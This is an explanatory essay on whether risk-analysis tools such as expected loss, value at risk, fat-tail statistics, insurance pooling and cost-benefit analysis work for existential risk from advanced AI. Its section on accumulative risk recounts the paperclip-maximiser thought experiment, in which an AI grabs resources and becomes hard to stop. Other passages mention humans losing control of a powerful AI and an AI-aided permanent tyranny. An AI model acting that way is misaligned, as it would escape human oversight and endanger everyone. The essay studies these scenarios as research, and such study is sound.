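# Existential risk and tail risk: do the standard tools of risk analysis work for advanced AI?

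## Expected loss, tail risk and how insurance works

Risk analysis means working out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much damage it would do. Engineers use it to decide how high to build a dike, banks to decide how much capital to hold against a market crash, and insurers to set premiums. Policymakers have started to ask for the same analysis of advanced AI, meaning today's most capable systems and the stronger ones that developers are trying to build. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, calls on its signatories to model systemic risks (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*). Some of the harms, such as cyberattacks, resemble ones that analysts already handle. Others fall under existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-term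 potential. Researchers disagree about whether methods developed for fires, floods and reactor accidents still work for harms that extreme.

### Three questions and an average

Many engineers use the definition of risk from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). The paper treats a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? It defines risk as the complete table of answers, where each row describes one scenario and gives its probability and a measure of the damage.

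Take a house worth $300,000 that has a 0.1% chance of burning down in any year. Its table has two rows. In one the house burns (probability 0.1%, damage $300,000) and in the other it doesn't (probability 99.9%, damage zero). To get from the table to a single number, an analyst multiplies each damage by its probability and adds up the results. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, writes this as

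E(d) = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

where each p is the probability of a scenario and each d is the damage it would do. The sum is the expected loss. For the house it comes to 0.001 × $300,000, or $300 a year.

Expected loss is popular because a decision-maker can compare it directly with the cost of a precaution, but very different situations can have the same expected loss. A certain bill of $300, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $300,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $300 million all have an expected loss of $300, though few households would be indifferent between them. For this reason Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula "probability times consequence" and preferred "probability *and* consequence". They wanted analysts to show the whole curve, with the size of the damage on the horizontal axis and the probability of at least that much damage on the vertical axis. The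 Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, made such curves famous by plotting the frequency of accidents that kill ten people, a thousand people and so on. Unlike the average, a curve shows whether the total comes from many small accidents or from a few enormous ones.

### Measuring the tail

The tail of such a curve is its far right-hand end, where the losses are very large and the probabilities very small. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) defines a tail risk as a low-probability risk that can have large consequences. Banks have two standard ways of measuring tail risk.

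To calculate value at risk, a bank picks a confidence level, say 97.5%, and finds the loss that it expects to exceed only 2.5% of the time. Expected shortfall at the same level is the average loss across the worst 2.5% of outcomes. The two can differ widely, as they do for the single house. Its value at risk at 97.5% is zero, because the chance of a fire is far smaller than 2.5%. All $300 of its expected loss falls within the worst 2.5% of outcomes, so its expected shortfall is $300 divided by 0.025, or $12,000.

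Until the reforms that followed the 2007–09 financial crisis, international capital rules for banks' trading losses relied on value at risk. The Basel Committee, which writes those rules, explains the problem in its *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019). Value at risk ignored losses with less than a 1% probability, so banks had an incentive to hold positions that looked safe in normal conditions but carried large tail risks. The revised rules use expected shortfall, which measures extreme losses better. But it is still an average, and somebody has to supply the rare losses and probabilities that go into it.

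### Thin tails and fat tails

How hard that is depends on how quickly probabilities fall as outcomes become more extreme. They fall quickly for human height, which has a thin tail. If the tallest person you have ever met was 2 metres tall, you may one day meet somebody taller, but the next record-holder will not be 4 metres tall. Hurricane damage has a fat tail, so a new record can be far above the old one. Cooke, Nieboer and Misiewicz (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Distributions*, note that before 2005 the costliest hurricane in the United States was Andrew, at $41.5 billion in 2011 dollars. Katrina then set the new record, at $91 billion.

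The standard example of a thin tail is the normal distribution, or bell curve, and the usual example of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution. Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, call a tail fat if it eventually declines like that of a Pareto distribution. In a Pareto distribution, doubling the size of a loss divides the chance of exceeding it by the same factor, however large the loss. That factor depends on a "shape" number. With shape 3, each doubling divides the chance by eight. With shape 1, it divides the chance by only two, so the tail is much fatter. In a normal distribution, the factor keeps growing, so very large values soon become practically impossible.

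| | Normal (thin tail) | Pareto (fat tail) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a value more than 3 standard deviations above the mean | 0.13% | 1.5% (shape 3) |
| Chance of a value more than 6 standard deviations above the mean | about 1 in a billion | about 1 in 300 (shape 3) |
| Chance that the largest of 10 values is at least double the second largest | 23% | 50% (shape 1) |
| Chance that the largest of 100 values is at least double the second largest | 0.2% | 50% (shape 1) |

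A standard deviation measures how widely values typically scatter around their average. The first row comes from Conte and Kelly and the last two from Cooke and colleagues. In the second row, the normal figure comes from Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), and the Pareto figure follows from the distribution's formula. The two columns differ by a factor of about ten at 3 standard deviations and by a factor of millions at 6, but an analyst who picks the wrong curve may hardly notice in ordinary years.

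Taleb compares height, which has thin tails, with wealth, which has fat tails. If two people have a combined height of 4.1 metres, the likeliest split is 2.05 metres each. If two people have a combined wealth of $36 million, the likeliest split is closer to $35,999,000 and $1,000 than to $18 million each. Similarly, a disastrous total loss under thin tails comes from many moderately bad results that happen to coincide, while under fat tails it usually comes from one event.

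Past data are a poor guide in the second case. The average settles slowly because rare events make up so much of it, and a short record will probably have missed them. Taleb reports that for one common Pareto distribution, 92% of observations fall below the true mean. With still fatter tails, the expected loss is infinite. Conte and Kelly describe an earlier study that fitted a normal curve to US hurricane damage. The curve implied that only 1% of storms should cost more than $31.1 billion, but three of the previous 71 had done so. After the hurricanes of 2005, the actuaries of the US National Flood Insurance Program gave that year's losses a weight of only 1% in their "historical average" so that, as they explained, the events of 2005 would not overwhelm the earlier experience. Cooke and colleagues quote this as a warning, because if the tail is fat, the year that looks like an outlier may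 contain most of the information.

### Randomness and ignorance

Uncertainty can come from randomness or from a lack of knowledge, and the second kind is called epistemic uncertainty. A sensible person might give a 50% chance of heads on the next toss of an ordinary coin, and also of a bent coin that nobody has ever tossed. But over 10,000 tosses, they would expect about 5,000 heads from the ordinary coin and have very little idea how many to expect from the bent one. The ordinary coin involves only randomness, while the bent coin also involves epistemic uncertainty, because nobody knows how often it lands heads. More tosses would reduce the epistemic uncertainty, but no amount of study would tell anyone how the next toss of a fair coin will land.

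Kaplan and Garrick built this difference into their definition. They used "frequency" for how often something happens over many trials and "probability" for a state of knowledge. On their account, a careful risk analysis assigns a probability to each possible frequency, which gives a family of curves instead of one. The reader can then see, for example, that the analyst is 90% confident that accidents of a given size happen no more than once a century. Under this definition, risk also depends on what the observer knows. They mention a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox, and the man, unaware of the snake, would have said that reaching in for his letters carried no risk.

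According to Touzet and colleagues, the uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic. There is little historical data, and outside researchers often cannot examine the systems. Developers train a model on data instead of designing its internal workings part by part, so even they find the result hard to interpret. Research might reduce some of this ignorance, but Touzet and colleagues expect much of it to last as long as developers keep building AI this way.

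### Ten thousand houses

Insurance turns a large, unpredictable loss for one person into a small and fairly predictable cost for many. The $300,000 house from earlier could be one of 10,000 such houses in a pool. Each has a 0.1% chance of burning down in a year, and a fire in one does not affect the chance of a fire in another.

The fair premium, the amount that exactly covers expected claims, is $300 per house. That average is not much use to an owner alone, who in any year loses either nothing or $300,000. The standard deviation of one house's yearly loss is $300,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999), or about $9,480, more than thirty times the expected loss. In the pool, the standard deviation of the average claim shrinks with the square root of the number of houses, so with 10,000 houses it is 100 times smaller, about $95. The pool should expect around ten fires and $3 million of claims a year. If it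 charged every owner $600, it would run short only in a year with more than twenty fires, which would happen roughly once in 600 years.

So the first thing insurance does is spread losses. Most owners would pay somewhat more than $300 for this, because losing a house hurts far more than a thousand times as much as losing $300. The extra pays for the insurer's staff, reserves and profit.

Insurance also puts a price on risk. An owner who has never thought about fire can learn from the premiums that this house has an expected loss of $300 a year and the one with the thatched roof $900. Insurers can also use premiums to reward prevention. If sprinklers halve the chance of a fire, they save the insurer $150 a year on average, which it can pass on as a discount. An owner who can install and maintain sprinklers for $100 a year then has a reason to do so. To offer the discount, the insurer must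 be able to tell which houses have sprinklers and how much they reduce the risk.

The arithmetic can fail when losses are correlated, meaning that they strike many policyholders at once. Insurers fear such losses because a fire that burns the whole town leaves nobody to share the bill. The arithmetic can also fail when the variance, the square of the standard deviation, is infinite. Resources' *Are Catastrophes Insurable* explains that pooling thins the tail if the variance is finite, but otherwise the tail stays fat however many policies the insurer adds. Taleb concludes that nobody should write an uncapped insurance contract where there is a risk of catastrophe. A cap protects the insurer, but the victims or the state bear any loss above it.

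Not knowing the fire rate is a problem for an insurer even when fires are independent and no loss can exceed $300,000. Suppose the houses use a new building material, and the insurer thinks there is a 90% chance that their yearly fire rate is 0.05% and a 10% chance that it is 0.55%. The average is still 0.1% and the fair premium is still $300. But if the higher rate is correct, it applies to every house in the pool, and claims will average $1,650 per house. Adding more houses averages away the luck of which ones burn, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the rate. The standard deviation of the average claim per house therefore never falls below $450, even with a million houses.

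### What has to be true for the tools to work

The house example works because all the inputs are known, starting with the list of what can happen. In 1981, Kaplan and Garrick responded to critics of the Reactor Safety Study who had objected that any list of accidents is finite and that the dangerous ones are those nobody has thought of. They proposed adding a row to the table for "other" accidents and estimating its frequency from the evidence, including the fact that no such accident had happened yet. They also argued that every alternative to nuclear power has its own unlisted accidents, so an incomplete list is not by itself a reason to reject reactors. This is a reasonable reply for an industry with many years of operation, but it is less helpful for estimating how much damage the "other" accidents would do. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that with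 frontier AI the relevant events "cannot be fully enumerated", and that probabilities lose much of their meaning when the set of outcomes is unclear. The paper contrasts this with drug safety, where regulators know what liver damage looks like and mainly need to find out how often a drug causes it.

The standard tools also need a usable probability. Kaplan and Garrick thought analysts should use one even when data are scarce, because they understood probability as the tool for handling a lack of data. Bank supervisors are stricter. Under the Basel Committee's revised rules, a bank may not include a risk in its expected-shortfall model if too few market prices exist to estimate it. The bank must instead set capital for that risk with a stress test, which calculates the loss in a specified bad scenario.

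Calculating expected loss also requires measuring every kind of damage on one scale. For a house, the scale can be the cost of rebuilding. Kaplan and Garrick allowed analysts to keep different kinds of damage, such as deaths and property, in separate columns, but anyone who wants a single total has to decide how much of one kind is equivalent to a given amount of another.

Insurance also works only if people are still there to pay the claim and use the money. The $300,000 is worth something only if the family, the insurer and a builder all survive the fire. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that an estimate of risk should take into account people's ability to cope with an accident, and they warn that this ability, on which insurance depends, may be zero if humans lose control of a powerful AI system.

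## How existential risk is distinguished from tail risk

A tail risk is a risk of an extreme loss that is rare, while an existential risk is a risk of an extreme loss that would be permanent for humanity as a whole, whether or not it is likely. A house fire is a tail risk for the owner because it is rare and severe, but it is not existential, since it affects one family, who can rebuild. Calling advanced AI a tail risk is therefore a different claim from calling it an existential risk, and either can be true without the other.

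### Bostrom's grid and Ord's three kinds

The philosopher Toby Ord credits the term "existential risk" to a 2002 paper by his Oxford colleague Nick Bostrom, according to the University of Oxford's *We're all playing Russian roulette*. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) quotes that paper's definition as any risk of an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom changed the wording slightly in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), defining an existential risk as one that threatens "premature" extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of the potential for "desirable future development".

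The word "premature" matters because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, and Bostrom counts that as a success if people first achieve a good part of their potential. He wrote "Earth-originating intelligent life" instead of "humans" so that evolving into another species would not automatically count as a catastrophe.

Bostrom also classified risks on a grid by scope and severity. Scope is the size of the population at risk, from one person, through a region and the whole world, to almost all future generations. Severity runs from imperceptible, through endurable, to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. Losing one hair is personal and imperceptible, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and crushing. A risk is existential if it would do crushing harm to almost all future generations, so a worldwide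 tyranny that soon ends does not qualify, however cruel it is.

Neither axis measures probability, so an event in the existential corner could be anything from almost impossible to almost certain. Bostrom suggests showing probability on a third axis.

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Greaves (2023), *Concepts of existential catastrophe*). In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) distinguishes three kinds: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. In an unrecoverable collapse, people survive but civilisation never returns. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation remains intact but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value", for example under a regime that uses advanced technology to make itself impossible to overthrow. The book's introduction excludes new dark ages, terrible as they would be,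 because humanity might recover from them. A worldwide collapse followed by a recovery would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

### Parfit's three outcomes

Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Parfit thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, so almost all of civilisation's possible history is still to come.

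A standard risk curve can miss the difference between these two wars. In a world of 8 billion people, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 8 billion. On a chart with deaths along the horizontal axis, like those in the Reactor Safety Study, the two wars would be almost on top of each other at the far right. An analyst who counted only deaths would treat them as nearly the same tail event. A chart of immediate deaths cannot show the loss of unborn generations, though philosophers disagree about how much that loss matters.

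Parfit's comparison also assumes that the 80 million survivors of the 99% war would rebuild. If they never did, that war would be an existential catastrophe too, and the gap between the two wars would shrink. Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably recover eventually even from a complete collapse. He argues that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why recovery would fail.

### Rare or likely, recoverable or not

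Probability and recoverability can be combined in four ways:

| | Humanity can recover | Humanity cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| **Rare** | A hurricane next year that does twice the damage of Katrina | Extinction within a century by an asteroid that nobody has yet found |
| **Likely** | A recession in at least one country within ten years | Extinction by an equally large asteroid that astronomers find on course for Earth, too late to deflect it |

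The hurricane is a tail risk but not an existential one. The undiscovered asteroid is both, since Bostrom judges extinction from natural causes extremely unlikely within a century. The asteroid on course for Earth would do the same damage, so it is also an existential risk, but it is not a tail risk because the impact is about to happen.

A risk can also move from one row to another over time. All-out nuclear war seems unlikely in most years, but Greaves cites President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of it during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 was "somewhere between one out of three and even".

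If advanced AI could cause extinction or a permanent loss of human control, it is an existential risk. Its probability is disputed. Some researchers think such an outcome very unlikely, while others think it far too probable to call a tail risk. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that estimates of 10–20% for existential risk from all causes this century were fairly typical among people who had studied the question, but added that such figures rest heavily on subjective judgement.

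The choice of row affects which tools fail. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe over some period is 0.1%. Value at risk at the 97.5% level would miss it, just as it missed the fire in the single house. If the chance is 10%, value at risk would equal the catastrophic loss, because 10% is above the 2.5% threshold. So the worry that standard measures overlook AI catastrophe because it is too rare applies only to the lower estimates. At the higher estimates, the measures capture the loss, but it still cannot be undone.

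Whether an event counts as rare also depends on the period considered. An event with a constant 1% chance per year has about a 63% chance of happening at least once in a century. Whether humanity could recover from the event does not depend on the period in the same way.

Definitions of catastrophic AI risk often leave out probability. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines catastrophic risk by the scale of the harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk.

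### What irreversibility takes away

An insurer that misjudges an ordinary risk may lose money, but it can correct the mistake. For the 10,000 houses built from a new material, a yearly fire rate of 0.05% would mean about five fires a year, and a rate of 0.55% would mean about 55, so a single year of claims would almost certainly show which rate is right. If it were the higher one, the insurer could raise its premiums and builders could stop using the material.

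Humanity cannot learn from an existential catastrophe and try again, so *The Precipice* calls for foresight instead of trial and error. Past experience still helps in assessing some risks. Humanity has survived asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, which Bostrom takes as good evidence that they are unlikely to destroy it in the next hundred. But that record gives little reassurance about a newly invented technology.

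Compensation also becomes impossible after an existential catastrophe. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive it. A permanent collapse or dystopia would leave survivors, but no payment could restore the future they had lost.

Death is also irreversible, and societies accept small risks of it all the time. After an ordinary fatal accident, however, other people can support the family, investigate the cause and change the rules. An existential catastrophe would destroy the society that does these things, or leave it permanently unable to recover.

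People can still learn from smaller failures and near misses. The Cuban Missile Crisis ended without a war, and the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct hotline the following year. How far such learning protects against an existential catastrophe from AI depends on whether smaller failures come first and whether they resemble the catastrophe.

### Disagreement over "potential"

Anyone who says that humanity has lost its potential has to decide which futures were worth having. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that research on existential risk has mostly relied on one unrepresentative answer, which they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in enhanced, "posthuman" ways of living. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of well-being, including that of people not yet born. Strong longtermists hold that,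 at least in some situations, people should choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future.

Cremer and Kemp's clearest example comes from Bostrom's list of existential catastrophes. Besides extinction, the list includes "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Bostrom defines technological maturity as coming close to the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. By this standard, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would accept this.

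Ord avoids the problem by leaving "potential" open in his definition. He wants humanity to first reduce existential risk to a low level and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what kind of future to aim for. Cremer and Kemp object that people can't identify threats to humanity's potential before deciding what that potential is.

Bostrom concedes that the concept of existential risk is partly evaluative, but argues that people can agree about many cases even if they disagree about moral theory. For example, almost everyone would call it a catastrophe if a small population lived miserably forever in a wrecked ecosystem while powerful technology went unused. He also argues that people who are unsure what they should value have a reason to keep their options open, and an existential catastrophe would eliminate most of them. Greaves points out that the only purely descriptive definition available,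 premature extinction, leaves out permanent tyranny and permanent collapse. Some people who don't think human extinction would be very bad would still want permanent tyranny to count as an existential catastrophe.

Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would want to avoid extinction. They object mainly to the rest of the existential risk category, where protecting one good future may mean giving up another. They propose studying the causes of global catastrophes and extinction separately from the ethics of whether extinction is bad and which kinds of society are good.

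That separation is practical for some of the work, because an analyst can estimate the chance of extinction without settling what makes a future good. Estimating the chance of a dystopia requires a view on what counts as one. Kaplan and Garrick's separate columns for different kinds of damage would also help, since readers can easily misunderstand a combined figure on its own. Cremer and Kemp note that journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction, although it also covers collapse and dystopia.

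### When nobody knows whether recovery is possible

Even people who agree on values may be unable to tell whether a disaster is permanent. Greaves imagines a totalitarian regime that takes over the world with the help of AI and looks certain to last, though someone living under it could never be sure. She also considers a regime with a "narrow escape hatch", a 1% chance that somebody eventually overthrows it. If "existential" required recovery to be impossible, this takeover would not count as existential, which seems wrong.

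Greaves prefers a definition based on the expected value of humanity's future, which works like expected loss but with the value of each possible future in place of the damage. An event is an existential catastrophe if it removes a large enough fraction:

V − V₁ > α(V − V₀)

Here V is the expected value before the event, V₁ is the expected value once the event happens, and V₀ is the value that would remain if humanity went extinct immediately. The fraction α is a matter of choice, and Greaves suggests that either 90% or 50% would be reasonable.

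Suppose V is 100, V₀ is zero, and a future without recovery is worth nothing. A nuclear war that leaves a 70% chance of full recovery reduces the expected value to 70. This loss of 30 is too small to count as existential at either α = 50% or α = 90%. If the chance of recovery is only 40%, the loss is 60, so the war counts as existential at α = 50% but not at α = 90%. The regime with the narrow escape hatch causes a loss of 99, so it counts as existential at both thresholds.

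Under this formula, a temporary loss could still be as large as the loss from extinction. In another of Greaves's invented cases, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people who live in torment. The sadist then dies and the world returns to normal. Greaves suggests that a definition might need a separate condition of permanence to exclude this case.

Cremer and Kemp consider the line between global catastrophes and existential ones "hazy and arbitrary". They argue that two analysts could classify the same disaster differently unless there is a standard for how severe the loss must be and how likely it must be to last. Greaves accepts that the threshold is vague but thinks it should be, because the concept is vague too.

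For many purposes an analyst can avoid the threshold by estimating the probability of the event and the probability that civilisation never recovers if it happens. Suppose a nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening this century and would leave a 5% chance that civilisation never recovers. It contributes 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%, to existential risk. An asteroid that had a 0.5% chance of hitting and would certainly kill everyone if it did would contribute the same amount. An analyst who dismissed the war as only a global catastrophe would leave out its contribution.

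The second probability is harder to estimate because no modern global civilisation has ever collapsed. Cremer and Kemp point out that economists struggle to forecast GDP even a year ahead. Bostrom's demand for a reason why recovery would fail is a useful check on estimates of this probability, but it doesn't provide a number.

### Ordinary harms that build up

In most discussions of existential risk from AI, the catastrophe is one sudden event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this view the decisive hypothesis and illustrates it with Bostrom's "paperclip maximiser" thought experiment. Someone tells a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than humans, to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI acquires computers and factories, and each one makes it easier for the AI to acquire more and harder for people to stop it. It continues until it has used up everything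 people need to live.

Kasirzadeh's alternative is the accumulative hypothesis. AI causes many smaller disruptions, which gradually weaken society until a modest shock sets off a collapse from which it can't recover. Her causal account has four steps:

1. Different AI systems cause local problems, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and lost jobs.
2. The problems spread through links between the economy, politics and the military.
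3. They make one another worse. When a government expands surveillance, for example, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.
4. Society becomes less able to correct itself. Past some threshold, a shock that it would once have absorbed causes failures that spread from one system to the next.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate almost impossible, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Household devices give hackers a way into critical systems, and mass surveillance has eroded trust in government. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. People no longer believe official information, so governments struggle to restore order or cooperate, and regional conflicts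 grow into larger wars.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and she points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Interconnection explains why a collapse might spread, but not why it would be permanent, as Bostrom's definition requires, and the world economy recovered from COVID-19. As it stands, the scenario makes a stronger case for a global catastrophe than for an existential one. Kasirzadeh also offers a weaker version of her hypothesis that claims only catastrophic risk, and she calls for computer simulations to test the idea.

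Even the weaker version would change an analyst's work. Adding up the rows of a risk table works if the scenarios don't affect one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a major attack on power grids has a 5% chance of happening in any year. In a resilient society, one such attack in 10,000 leads to collapse, so the yearly risk of collapse from these attacks is 1 in 200,000. If years of smaller harms weaken the society until one attack in ten leads to collapse, the yearly risk rises to 1 in 200. The attacks are no larger or more frequent than before, so an analyst who looked only at them would miss the change.

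The analyst would therefore have to track the condition of society as well as possible shocks. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) similarly think that, in the collapse of complex systems, vulnerabilities and exposure to hazards may contribute most to existential risk. Chin links tail risks to causal chains with feedback, in which a minor disruption can have disproportionate effects. On this view, frequent small harms and the rare enormous one are stages of a single process, so it makes little sense to assign them to separate teams that don't share their findings.

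To guard against a decisive catastrophe, Kasirzadeh recommends central controls on advanced AI development, similar to those against the spread of nuclear weapons. For an accumulative catastrophe, she recommends a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

The accumulative path would also leave more room for learning, because many smaller harms would come before the collapse. But regulators could use these harms as warnings only if they could tell that society was approaching the threshold, and Kasirzadeh lists better ways of detecting this as an open problem.

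## The case for using ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Some economists think extinction risk belongs in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, even one that gives future generations no weight. If advanced AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, then each person alive faces an extra 1% chance of death, and governments already put a monetary value on chances of death when they write safety rules for cars and aircraft. On this view, an analyst can set aside much of the argument about humanity's potential.

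### The price of a small risk

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 for a device that cuts their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average the devices would prevent one death. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people pay for small cuts in their risk of death, per death avoided. It doesn't mean any of the 10,000 would agree to die for $10 million.

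In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones reports that US agencies routinely value a life at about $10 million or more, and he applies the same figure to AI. To remove a 1% chance of death, a person should be willing to pay 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. That is more than a year of US GDP per person, which is about $85,000, but the payment protects all the years the person has left, perhaps 40. Spread over two decades, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person.

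Jones uses Covid-19 to check whether such sums are realistic. The disease killed roughly 0.3% of the people it threatened, and the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on economic activity to avoid it. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. Using an earlier model, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that society would be willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

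The $100,000 is a price for removing the whole risk. Nobody knows how to do that, so Jones also needs to work out how much people should pay for a partial reduction.

### Trading consumption for safety

His model has one typical person with an income y, who divides it between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. The chance of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises. The danger comes only once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

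u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV

Here u(c) is the person's well-being from consumption during the period, and V is their well-being from the rest of their life if humanity survives. The factor β gives V slightly less weight because it comes later.

An extra dollar of safety costs the person u′(c), the well-being they would have got from consuming it. In return, the risk falls a little, and the gain is that fall multiplied by the value of the life ahead. If the gain is larger than the cost, the person should spend more, and if it is smaller, less. At the best level of spending the two are equal:

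u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

To turn this into a share of income, Jones multiplies both sides by x and divides them by u′(c)c. The left side becomes x/c, the ratio of safety spending to consumption. If s is the share of income that goes on safety, this ratio is s/(1 − s). The right side splits into three factors:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ(x) × βV/(u′(c)c)

The first factor, η, is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second is the risk, and the third is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

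For a rough answer, Jones sets η at 0.01, so that 1% more spending removes only one ten-thousandth of the risk. He takes the risk to be 1%, which is an assumption, though a lower one than the 5% or 10% that the median AI researcher gave in a large survey. Annual consumption per person is about $56,000, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. The product is

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

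Jones regards all three inputs as low, so he concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP on safety could be justified.

For a more exact answer, he has to specify how the risk responds to money. In his baseline, half of the 1% risk would remain however much people spent. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the other half, bringing the total risk down from 1% to 0.75%. Each further dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. With these settings, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The 15.8% figure is far above 1.8% mainly because spending is much more effective in the full model, where η is 0.275 at the best level of spending.

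Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk without any spending is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk instead of 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| The value of a statistical life is $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |
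| People also care about one future generation as large as today's population | 29.5% |

Every figure is above 5%, but the assumptions about what money can achieve are guesses. Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars of safety research removes, whereas road engineers can count deaths before and after they install a crash barrier.

### When it is best to spend nothing

In some versions of the model, even the first dollar of safety costs more than it gains, so the best amount to spend is zero. This happens, approximately, when

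ξ × T × WTP < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, and T is the number of years before the danger comes. WTP, or "willingness to pay", is the share of one year's GDP that people would give to remove all the removable risk. In the baseline, WTP is 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 0.6. (The value of life is 120 years of consumption instead of 180 because the typical person will be ten years older when the danger comes and later years count for slightly less.) The left side of the condition is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile.

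If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the left side would be 0.3 and the best spending would be zero. The best spending would also be zero if spending were one-fifth as effective. Jones's model therefore avoids an objection sometimes made to arguments from extinction, that they would justify any expense against any danger, however improbable. Under the model, spending against a 0.1% chance that everyone dies would be worthwhile only if a measure worked much better than the baseline assumes.

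Since nobody knows the right settings, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from 0% to 100%, and the value of a statistical life from $5 million to $15 million. The effectiveness of spending and the length of the period also varied. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was nearly always either zero (33.1% of runs) or at least 1% of GDP (65.1%). When Jones let the risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 12.8%.

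These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so the 65% is not the probability that spending 1% of GDP is worthwhile. Somebody who thought the risk was probably below 0.2% would get an answer of zero much more often. The 8.1% is an average of the best answers for different worlds, but a government would have to pick one level of spending without knowing which world it was in.

Jones has kept to his conclusion since the first draft of March 2025. A later version, a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, again argues that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios. In slides from August 2025, he ended with the more modest claim that it is "straightforward" to justify a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, when 1% of US GDP was more than $310 billion a year, Jones said he couldn't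 give exactly how much spending was justified, but that it was far above current spending.

### Why governments spend so little

Jones credits Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, with making this kind of argument earlier. In *Catastrophe* (2004), Posner used the value of life to argue that people should be willing to pay a lot to avoid existential risks.

Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. Governments therefore don't need, in their view, the well-known argument for preventing catastrophes that rests on the value of the far future. That argument implies that people alive today should accept extreme sacrifices for even a small cut in existential risk, and they think a democratic government can't adopt such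 a policy.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can place a high value on even a small reduction in existential risk. The United States has about 340 million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points in the chance that they all die is worth $340 billion, or roughly 1% of a year's GDP. This calculation leaves out people in other countries and people not yet born.

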